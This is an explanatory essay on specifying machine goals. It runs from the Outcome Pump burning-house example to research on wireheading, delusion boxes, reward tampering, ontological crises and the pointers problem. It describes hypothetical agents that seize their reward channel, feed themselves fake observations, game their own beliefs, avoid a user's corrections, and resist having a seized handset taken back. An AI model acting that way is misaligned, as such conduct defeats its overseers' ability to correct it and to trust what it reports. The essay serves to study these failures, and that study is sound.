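# Goals defined over physical states, and machines that reach them by unintended routes

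## The burning-house example and the ideas it uses

One way to give a machine a goal is to build it to raise a number it receives as input, as a game-playing program raises its points. Another is to write a rule that scores arrangements of the physical world, and build the machine to bring about arrangements with a high score. The machine can't satisfy a rule about the world by tampering with a points counter, but it may still satisfy the rule through events that the person who wrote it would have tried hard to prevent.

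A well-known illustration comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The essay is dated 24 November 2007 on GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. In his example, a person uses a powerful device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building blows up. He has since added a note that the example is not literally about an AI, and the device in it is far simpler than one. Other writers have still applied it to AI. In *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 retelling, the device stands for advanced AI in general, replacing the popular picture of a super-butler that does whatever people ask.

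### The story

In Yudkowsky's example, the reader's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The reader uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout for help. But the reader has a device in one pocket, called the Outcome Pump.

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. In Yudkowsky's first example, the user connects the device's sensors to a coin, sets the device to keep resetting time until the coin lands heads, then flips the coin and sees heads. The device selects among things that could have happened anyway, without breaking the laws of physics. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the device suffers a mechanical failure before the outcome occurs.

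The user can also ask for as much of something as possible by supplying what Yudkowsky calls a future function, which sets the chance of a reset for each possible future. The better a future scores, the less likely the device is to undo it. For example, someone with a mysterious machine that dispenses money could make resets less likely as the sum rises. They would then tend to get a large sum without having to know in advance how much was possible.

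The controls don't accept English, so the user has to build the request using a 3D scanner that covers the immediate surroundings and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders and has the device find the match in the scan. Next the user extends the selection to the rest of the connected object, which gives her whole body. Finally the user sets the future function so that a reset becomes less likely the further her body is from the centre of the building.

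The user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck, though the shout has no effect on what follows, and presses Enter. For a moment nothing seems to happen, and the user looks round for a fire engine or a strong runner who might carry her out. Then the gas main under the building explodes, destroying the building and throwing the mother's broken body into the sky, away from where the building's centre used to be. Yudkowsky's story continues with a panic button that comes too late and some amended requests, but the essential elements are already present.

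The user specified a large distance and the device produced one. An engineer who examined the device after the fire would find every part in working order, so a malfunction does not explain the result. The other usual explanations for a wish that goes wrong do not fit either. Nobody meant the mother any harm, since the device has no feelings, and it could not have twisted the user's words because it took in no words.

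Yudkowsky points out that a person who heard the same request might help, or might pretend not to hear, but would never think of exploding the building. People making a request don't even consider plans they would find appalling, so the request sounds much safer to them than it is. The Outcome Pump doesn't rule out such plans, and it judges a gas explosion, like any other future, only by the resulting distance.

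### Older tales of granted wishes

Stories about wishes that come true with terrible consequences are much older than computers, and people who write about machines have long borrowed them. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story from the start of the twentieth century, an ageing couple, the Whites, get a dried paw that grants three wishes. Mr White wishes for two hundred pounds. The next day a man from their son's employer tells them that their son has been killed by machinery at work. The firm admits no liability but will pay them two hundred pounds in recognition of his services.

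Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), read the story as a warning to engineers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that many such tales assume that magic carries out requests literally, and he expected similar trouble from automatic machines. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants may win by those rules while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its own survival.

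Wiener attributed much of the danger to speed. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before it has finished, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He returned to the monkey's paw in a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that magic grants what you ask for, not what you intend. A father who wants £200, but not through his son's death, has to put that condition into the wish. Wiener added that people normally get what they want by watching their progress and turning back when it goes wrong, and that they lose this chance with a machine nobody can inspect until the end. The user outside the burning building is in that position because there is nothing to see between pressing the Enter key and the explosion.

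Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to the problem from programming. In his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), he expected that people would one day stop writing out detailed procedures. They would express their intentions through gestures and examples, and large programs would write the procedures for them. The first risk he saw was that the more methods we let a servant choose from, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. We may not find out that the servant has misinterpreted our goals until it is too late to turn back. The Outcome Pump is an extreme case, since its user lets it use almost any method that physics allows.

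Minsky saw a second risk in the people giving the orders. He thought their goals were themselves ambiguous, not just hard to express. This concern applies less to the burning house than to most cases, because the user clearly wants the mother alive. The request still ends in her death, so confusion about the main aim cannot be the whole explanation.

The closest relative of the Outcome Pump in the academic literature is a genie. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagined an unstoppably powerful one that gives you fifty years to produce a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its master says. Tell it to maximise pleasure, and it uses all available resources to fill the universe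 with copies of the smallest possible mind, each one repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. Muehlhauser and Helm expect unwanted results of this sort from any existing moral theory, and they trace them to two properties of the genie:

- Superpower: the genie has unprecedented power to reshape reality, and so achieves its goals by highly efficient methods that people do not expect.
- Literalness: the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so acts in ways that offend common sense and miss the subtlety of what people value.

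The Outcome Pump is completely literal. It is powerful by everyday standards but much less so than the genie, since it cannot break the laws of physics and fails if the user asks for something too improbable. Its task is also smaller. It has to get one woman out of one building in a few minutes, while the genie has to apply a moral code to the whole universe. In Yudkowsky's account, then, the trouble can start with an ordinary task, even if nobody is trying to write down a complete ethics.

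The Outcome Pump story also differs from several of its predecessors in that nobody intends the harm. Wiener mentions the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights*, who frees a genie that has vowed to destroy him. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate come to regret it, and a reader can reasonably suspect that the son's death was meant to prove this. Nobody built the Outcome Pump to teach a lesson, and it would have favoured a gentler future if that future had scored higher.

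### The terms, as they apply to the house

The *intent* is what the person giving the goal wants, including conditions that the person never states. Here the user wants the mother to leave the building alive and, if possible, unhurt. The device receives only a *proxy measure*, a quantity that it scores in place of what the user wants. In this case, the quantity is the distance from the mother's body to the building's centre. Distance looks like a sensible thing to ask for because people far from a burning building are generally safer than people inside it. An *unintended route*, such as the explosion, is a course of events that scores well on the proxy measure but violates the intent.

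A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the machine should prefer. Write *x* for the position of the mother's body in some outcome and *c* for the position of the building's centre. The user's rule is then

U = |x − c|

or, in words, the distance between them. Suppose that a firefighter would set her down on the pavement thirty metres away, and that the blast throws her a hundred metres. (Yudkowsky gives no figures; these are only for illustration.) The rule gives the rescue 30 and the explosion 100, and so ranks the explosion first. Whether she is breathing has no effect on either number. Strictly speaking the Outcome Pump works with reset chances and not with utilities, but because those chances fall as the distance grows, they put the possible futures in the same order.

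An *optimiser* is any process that makes futures scoring higher on some function more likely. It need not think or plan. A firefighter planning a way up the stairs is an optimiser, but so is the Outcome Pump, which only undoes futures. Muehlhauser and Helm apply the idea to machines of much greater ability. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, and skill at reaching goals does not make a machine honest or modest. They add that such a machine need not be sentient or understand anything in the philosopher John Searle's sense.

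The *world state* is the arrangement of the physical world at a given time, whether or not the machine senses it. It includes the mother's location even if smoke hides her. An *observation* is the output of the machine's sensors, in this case the scanner, and it can differ from the world state. If the scanner misidentified a neighbour on the lawn as the mother, its output would show her as safe while she was still indoors.

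A *reward signal* is a number that a machine receives through an input channel and that its makers have built or trained it to increase. Yudkowsky's story has no such channel, but it would have one if the Outcome Pump were replaced by a rescue robot and the user pressed a button on a handset to send the robot a point for every metre the mother moved away from the fire. The robot could then collect points by carrying her out, or by taking the handset and pressing the button itself.

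Muehlhauser and Helm, not Yudkowsky, contrast utility functions with reward signals, in a note to their chapter that relies on work from 2011 and 2012 by Daniel Dewey, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, and Bill Hibbard. The burning house fits the utility-function side of that contrast, though a little loosely. In the coin example the device keeps resetting until its sensors register heads, and the rescue also depends on a scanner. The device might therefore have equally accepted a future in which the scanner wrongly reported that the mother was far away. The story doesn't show whether it would, because the scanner correctly reports that her body is far from the building.

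Several features of the setup could have produced the bad result. The user based the score on the position of a body, and the scanner identified that body by its looks and connected parts, a test that a corpse can pass as well as a living woman. The user treated distance as a measure of safety. The device favoured ever greater distances, when a weaker preference might have left time for the fire engine to arrive. No instruction ruled out explosions. Changing any one of these might have saved the mother, or might only have led to a different accident.

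## Reward signals, sensor readings and physical states

A user who replaces the Outcome Pump with a rescue robot still has to decide whether the robot will score reward signals, sensor readings or physical states.

One is the reward signal from the user's handset, with a point for each metre the mother has moved. The robot's score at time *t* is the number that arrives:

U = rₜ

Another is a record of observations. The robot carries a scanner that reports a position for the mother at every moment, and it computes a score from all the readings so far. It might, for instance, take the latest reported position, x̂, and measure from there to the building's centre, *c*:

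U = f(o₁, …, oₜ) = |x̂ − c|

The last is the world state. Here the robot uses the distance rule from the original story, with *x* as the mother's actual position:

U = |x − c|

The three scores match as long as the equipment works and the user presses the button faithfully. If the robot takes the handset and presses the button itself, only the reward rises. If a fault adds a hundred metres to every scanner reading, only the observation score rises. The world-state score changes only when the mother moves.

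The robot can't evaluate a formula over the world state *x*, because it only has readings from which it can estimate *x*. The robot's builder has to give it a substitute that it can compute, and the choice of substitute determines whether the robot gains anything by deceiving itself.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

A machine is *wireheading* when it raises its reward signal by interfering with the channel that produces it, instead of doing the task. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner. Hibbard (2012) recounts in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. A robot that grabs the handset does much the same thing.

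In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which goals would lead a very capable machine to behave like this. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and theirs are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives each one a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run it. Ring and Orseau used it because only an agent without computational limits is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so its failures cannot be due to a lack of ability.

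They then put a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. The world produces an observation, the box applies a program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it as part of any action. In the rescue, the box would be a filter the robot could install between itself and the scanner. Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in what they score.

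| Agent | What raises its score | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists could hold it back. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is then worth more than *P*. Honest work is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), a generous limit that assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the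 time that

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box works if honest work earns half the maximum reward, and about 91% sure if honest work earns nine-tenths. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent scores a single point when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the value of that point halves with each step it waits. It can use the box to produce the shortest string of observations that passes the test. If this takes two steps and the real task takes ten, the box is the better choice whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 256. The prediction-seeking agent has the box show something easy to predict, such as a blank screen.

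The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because it wrote the program in the box and would learn little about the outside world from what the box displays. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of their agents to behave as designed. A robot built this way would leave its scanner alone, but it would be little help in the rescue because it would have no particular reason to move the mother. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's goal is very specialised, while designers want a method that works for many different tasks. He also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, although written formally, are not complete proofs.

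The agents that use the box differ in how much they can still learn about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves. This difference matters in the second half of Ring and Orseau's analysis, where the environment can rewrite the agent's own program. In the case they work through, the only possible replacement is a simpleton that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact, so it acts like an agent whose only task is to survive. A robot that had seized the handset might therefore not sit idle, because it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to take it back.

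Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau's agent does not have this limitation, because they place its program inside the environment, where the agent can learn what threatens the program.

Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), objected more generally to reward as a goal for very intelligent machines. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. The designers want the mother out of the building, and they send reward when they see progress, but the agent has reason to move her only while that is the best way to get reward. Once there is a better way, Dewey expects the agent to alter its surroundings to get the reward, whether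 or not this achieves what the designers intended. This would not be a malfunction, because from the agent's own perspective, in Ring and Orseau's words, "it is just doing its job".

According to *Delusion Box*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The burning-house essay does not use that argument.

Scoring the whole record of observations does not by itself remove the problem. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a proposal to replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility computed from its entire sequence of actions and observations. The post objects that this function still takes in only what the agent can see, not what is going on outside it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this weakness. It has no reward signal to seize, but it can feed itself the observations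 that count as success.

### Computing utility from a model

In Hibbard's solution, the agent first infers a *world model*, an internal representation of the world state, from the history of its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model. He got the idea by thinking about his own motives. While writing, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them to be reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his mental model of the dogs. Since he cared about them, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

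In the simpler of his two worked examples, the environment has a true-or-false variable, *s*. On three steps out of four, *s* keeps its previous value, and on the fourth it takes a random one. The agent receives an observation, *o*, that normally equals *s*. The agent's delusion box is a switch it can flip to make *o* show any value it chooses. At each step the agent guesses the next value of *s*, scoring 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

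During a training period, the agent learns that *s* and *o* are different. It flips the switch for a step or two, flips it back, and finds that *o* returns to its earlier value. Because the switch had overwritten *o*, the agent infers that a hidden variable stored that value, and adds the variable to its model. Hibbard's utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent matches this description to the hidden variable.

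With the switch off, the agent can predict *s* perfectly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other. Its average score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent leaves the switch on, it loses track of *s* and has to guess blindly, so its average score falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the switch off. If the designer had told it to match *o* instead, it could have turned the switch on, set *o* to agree with each guess, and scored 1 every time. The two cases differ only in which variable the utility function uses.

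A rescue robot of this kind would gain nothing by covering its scanner with a picture of an empty building. Its model would record that the robot had put the picture there, and the picture would make it harder for the robot to find and move the mother.

The agent protects its sensors only because it needs the information. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent that had already learned an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would no longer value observing it. He offers two examples rather than a general proof. The designer has to know enough about the environment to describe what matters, and the agent has to match that description to something in its learned model, which can introduce further errors.

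A bad model of the world can also cause accidents that don't involve wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. A utility function based on his model of the world would not have prevented this.

Such an agent could also cheat by rewriting its own utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it will not, provided that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function, so a future in which the robot is content to leave the mother inside scores badly, however well it would score under the new function. Hibbard gives the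 same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict, because he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now.

### Where the incentive comes from

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe both kinds of agent in the same notation, so that the difference between them shows up in a single term. They split the world state, *s*, into two parts. The inner state covers things such as the mother, the building and the street. The rest is a distortion, *dₛ*, which represents the condition of the reward channel. Someone with the true utility function, *u\**, looks at the state and issues an inner reward, *u\*(s)*. The agent never sees this number. It receives

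r = dₛ(u\*(s))

The distortion leaves the inner reward unchanged if the channel is intact, but it can return the maximum value, whatever the inner reward was, if the agent has seized the channel.

Now let B(s | a) be the probability that the agent gives to state *s* after action *a*, and B(r | s) the probability it gives to receiving reward *r* in that state. The values of an action to a reward agent and to a utility agent are

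V_reward(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

V_utility(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

where the first sum runs over states and rewards and the second over states.

Suppose the robot can either carry the mother thirty metres down the street, or leave her at the building's centre and rig the handset to always send 999. The reward agent compares 30 with 999 and rigs the handset. The utility agent scores her distance from the centre, so it compares 30 with 0 and carries her out. The reward agent has an incentive to tamper because its actions can change the distortion and it scores the distorted number. The utility agent can change the distortion just as easily, but *r* does not appear in its formula, so it gains nothing by doing so.

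Everitt and Hutter point out that defining an agent's goal over the physical state does not always stop it from tampering with its reward channel, because the condition of that channel is part of the physical state. If a designer wrote a utility function that scores the state "the handset is sending 999", the agent would seize the handset as readily as any reward agent. Only utility functions that ignore the distortion and depend on the inner state alone protect against this.

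Somebody also has to write the utility function, and Everitt and Hutter regard this as the main drawback. This is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world inside a neural network that its designers cannot read. Dewey proposed instead that the agent learn what to value. It would start with a pool of possible utility functions, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as evidence came in. But an agent that learns from rewards may have a reason to tamper with the evidence.

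In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program is unsure what its makers want. It gives a probability of two-thirds to the correct view, that losing is bad, and one-third to the view that losing is good. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 on both views, or it can lose, which is worth −1 on the correct view and 1 on the other. Judged by its present beliefs, losing is worth

(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3

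and the neutral position is better. But the program can also lose on purpose and fix its reward at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is consistent only with the view that losing is good, so the program foresees that it will become certain of that view, and it values the whole plan at 1. It has no need to satisfy its makers if it can arrange to believe that they wanted something easier.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid an action if the rewards the agent expects to receive after it differ from those predicted by its current beliefs about the utility function. Losing and fixing the reward at 1 fails this test, because the agent currently believes that a loss has only a one-in-three chance of earning a reward of 1. In a toy simulation with twenty states, the ordinary reward agent always chose a state with a distortion that gave it the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule left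 the restricted agent with only undistorted states to choose from. The results cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how to build the matching beliefs that the rule needs for a realistic machine.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

In practice, reward usually comes from a program, called a reward function, that takes in information about the world and returns a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with this program and tampering with its input. They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The agent's task is to gather diamonds.

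In one version, two settings determine the reward for each diamond and each rock. The agent can flip them between +1 and −1 by standing on certain squares. The settings are initially wrong and reward rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them so that diamonds give +1 and rocks −1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting all the diamonds and rocks.

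Everitt and colleagues trace the solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge all possible futures by the reward function it has now. Write *Sₜ* for the state at a later time *t*, *θₜ* for the settings at that time, and *θₖ* for the settings at the present time, *k*. The agent stops maximising

Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

and maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ)

instead. In the first formula, the agent can raise its total by changing the later settings. In the second, it is too late to change the settings that count. A future with altered settings and a pile of worthless objects in the goal area gets whatever score the present settings give to that pile.

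This takes away the reward for tampering, but the agent may still have a reason to stop anyone from changing its settings. It does if it plans on the assumption that its later actions will follow its later settings. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, which preserves a mistake in its settings. An agent that plans as though its present settings will govern all its later actions has no such reason. It neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

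Their result also requires that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the settings, for instance, the agent might change the settings to convince them that it would cooperate.

In another version of the grid, the agent leaves the reward function alone. It can see only the four squares nearest to it in one direction, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a special square. Everitt and colleagues compare these fakes to little pictures taped over part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Judging the future by the present reward function does not prevent this, because the function works as written but receives false observations.

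To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still represent where the real diamonds are. The method depends on whether the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and whether the agent's observations sometimes reveal real progress. If the agent could never find out where the diamonds were, its beliefs would not contain that information.

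They also show that a goal over histories can avoid the problem in principle, if the history includes actions as well as observations. On the grid, the designer could reward the agent only for going one step up, then to the right, then stopping. A fake diamond would bring no reward because fetching it would break the sequence. But a designer who knows the right sequence could program the agent to follow it directly. A belief about the world is useful because it lets the designer refer to diamonds without listing every series of events that would lead to one, even though the belief contains no more information than the history behind it.

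Designers can also isolate or encrypt the reward system to keep the agent away from it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather design agents that have no reason to get around them.

### What changes in the rescue

The Outcome Pump's user thinks of the goal as the mother's distance from the fire, which is a fact about the world. But the device calculates that distance from a scan and, as far as we know from the story, has no world model to check the result against. Its goal is therefore defined over observations, and a faulty scanner could satisfy it as well as a real rescue. The device would only have to leave the fault alone if it happened, not plan it.

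The device may also be vulnerable to something like tampering with the reward function. The mechanical failures that Yudkowsky mentions plausibly occur because a broken device cannot reset time, so a future in which the device breaks will remain in place however low that future scores.

A better rescue machine would score the mother's position in an accurate world model, ignore the condition of its own equipment, and judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had. It would gain nothing from a faulty scanner or a stolen handset. It would still choose the gas explosion, because the blast throws her further than a firefighter would carry her. This involves no tampering, and a more accurate model would only make the machine more certain of the result. Everitt and colleagues set such cases aside, since their methods prevent tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

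The button would have handled the explosion better. A user who saw the mother's body thrown from the building would not press it, however far she had travelled, and a robot that could predict this would expect no reward from causing the blast. Everitt and Hutter list this ease of control among the advantages of reinforcement learning, because people can give reward according to how satisfied they are with the result, without defining satisfaction beforehand. The robot would still have a reason to take the handset, however. Replacing the button with a formula for distance removes that reason, but then nobody is left to judge whether the woman it has moved is alive.

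## How a machine picks out a person in its model of the world

To apply the rule U = |x − c|, a machine needs a value for *x*, the position of the user's mother. No scanner outputs a quantity called "mother", so the machine has to find something in its scan or world model that counts as her and measure the distance from there to *c*.

In Yudkowsky's essay, the user's photograph of the mother matches whatever looks most like it, which could be the mother, her identical twin or a wax bust of her on the piano. If a blanket covers her face, the photograph may match nothing.

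The next step is to select whatever is connected to her head, and the result depends on where she is. If she is standing in the middle of a room, the selection might stop at the soles of her feet. If she is in bed, a crude version of the rule would also select the mattress, the bed frame, the floor and eventually the whole building. A selection that includes the whole building can't be moved further from the building's centre.

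Later, the essay parodies a wish with every loophole closed, in which the user defines their mother as "the woman who shares half my genes and gave birth to me". This rules out the twin and the bust, but it relies on DNA and a birth decades ago, and a 3D scan shows neither. It also fits nobody if the user was conceived from a donated egg, because one woman supplied the genes and another gave birth.

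Her corpse fits this definition, as it does the other two descriptions. The parody wish has to separately forbid the device to wait until the fire is over and a rescue worker can carry out the body. The user could add the word "living", but the machine would then need a way to identify life. Yudkowsky asks whether a cryonically frozen head is a person, and whether Terri Schiavo was one. She was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. People disagree about such cases even when they know all the physical facts.

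### Matching a description to a model

The model-based agent that Hibbard proposed as a remedy for wireheading has the same difficulty. Its designer must write the utility function before the agent learns its world model, so the function can only contain a specification that the agent later matches to something in that model.

How hard it is to specify a person in a machine's model depends on how much the designer knows about the environment. A designer who knows it completely, as in chess, can program the model in advance and refer to its parts by name, while one who knows nothing about it has no basis for a specification. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. He allows the specification to take almost any form, including text, images, sounds and tables of numbers. For a person, it might combine a name and address with a physical description and photographs.

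The more elaborate of his two worked examples shows a successful match. The environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can see two of them. Most of the time, the pair of values it sees cycles through a seven-step sequence. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable that it can't see. Its utility function equals 1 whenever the agent's guess matches "the environment variable that it does not observe", and the agent connects this phrase to the variable it inferred.

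The same phrase would fail in an environment with no hidden variables, and it would be ambiguous in one with two. According to Hibbard, an agent that finds no match may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find one. Neither response would help a woman who needs rescuing from a fire. A robot that finds several matches could do more damage, because it might confidently rescue the wrong woman.

Hibbard does not explain how the matching would work. He assumes the utility function includes an algorithm for it, and he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good specifications. He also thinks people do something similar, since we learn a model of the world and then attach our motives to structures in it, such as those that represent our mothers. This is a reason to think matching is possible, but it doesn't tell a designer how to do it. Hibbard adds that the match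 may change as the agent keeps learning.

### When the model changes

A match that works today may therefore stop working when the agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011) examined this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An *ontology* is the set of things and states that a model contains. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and can no longer tell what its old goal refers to. In De Blanc's example, an agent tries to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and it has to work out what to keep constant.

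His method is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one, and to use the old utility function there. Let φ(i | j) be the probability that state *j* of the new model corresponds to state *i* of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) · U₀(i)

where the sum runs over the old states. A new state that clearly corresponds to one old state gets its utility. If the match is uncertain, the new state gets a weighted average.

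To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts by itself. If *T₀* and *T₁* stand for the two models' predictions about the effects of an action, this means

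T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ

and the same has to hold with the models swapped. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error. Only the structure of the models matters, so it makes no difference what anyone has named the states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. The best result from ten runs of the search was the following map.

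| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with roughly equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if the original goal had been to stand on square 2, the same formula would give the new square 2 a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, even though nobody had said that the middle of the corridor was half as good.

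De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. The method applies only to models with a finite list of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

Even a perfect translation would preserve any gaps in the old goal. Suppose a rescue robot starts with a model in which "her body is on the lawn" is a single state, and later learns enough biology to distinguish a living body from a dead one. Both new states correspond to the old one, so the formula gives them the same utility, and the robot's goal still doesn't depend on whether she is alive.

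### Things that exist in the user's model

The designer in de Blanc's example knows the old model because they wrote it. But the user's idea of their mother is part of a model in the user's head, which neither the designer nor the robot can inspect. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that any machine meant to help people get what they want faces this difficulty.

He treats a person as an idealised decision-maker with their own world model. Most of that model consists of *latent variables*, which are things the person infers rather than senses directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. What people value depends mainly on these variables. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. A machine that merely convinced them of this would not have given them what they wanted.

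But some latent variables don't correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are, though ghosts don't exist. A machine that adopts this person's model also adopts the person's mistakes, while a machine that uses its own, more accurate model may find nothing in it that matches what the person cares about.

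The user's mother is easier to find in a machine's model of the world than a ghost. Wentworth points out that the concept of a tree picks out a real pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice and use this. Living human bodies also form a useful pattern, so an accurate model of the street would probably represent them somehow. Other parts of what the user means by "my mother" may be harder to find. The user might believe she has a soul, or might not regard a woman who had lost all her memories as the same person.

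Asking the user does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It could ask for a ranking of its possible actions instead, but the person may not be able to predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into the person's model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's model.

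### The dispute over smiley faces

Designers could also give the machine many labelled examples and let it work out the category. Hibbard proposed something like this in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

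Hibbard (2006) defended himself in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, to several discussion lists. He called the scenario inconsistent because it requires a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human being. He argued that people broadly agree about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as they do if agreement with them reinforced its learning. He had also already abandoned the hard-wired recogniser, proposing in a 2004 paper that the machine should continue to learn how to recognise people and their emotions.

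Yudkowsky set out his side in *Magical Categories* (2008). He accepted that any capable machine could distinguish a smiley face from a smiling person. But the machine must also put the two in the same category or in different ones, and the pictures alone do not determine which is right. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. A rule that counts only human smiles fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley faces. Training included no molecular smiley faces, so which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

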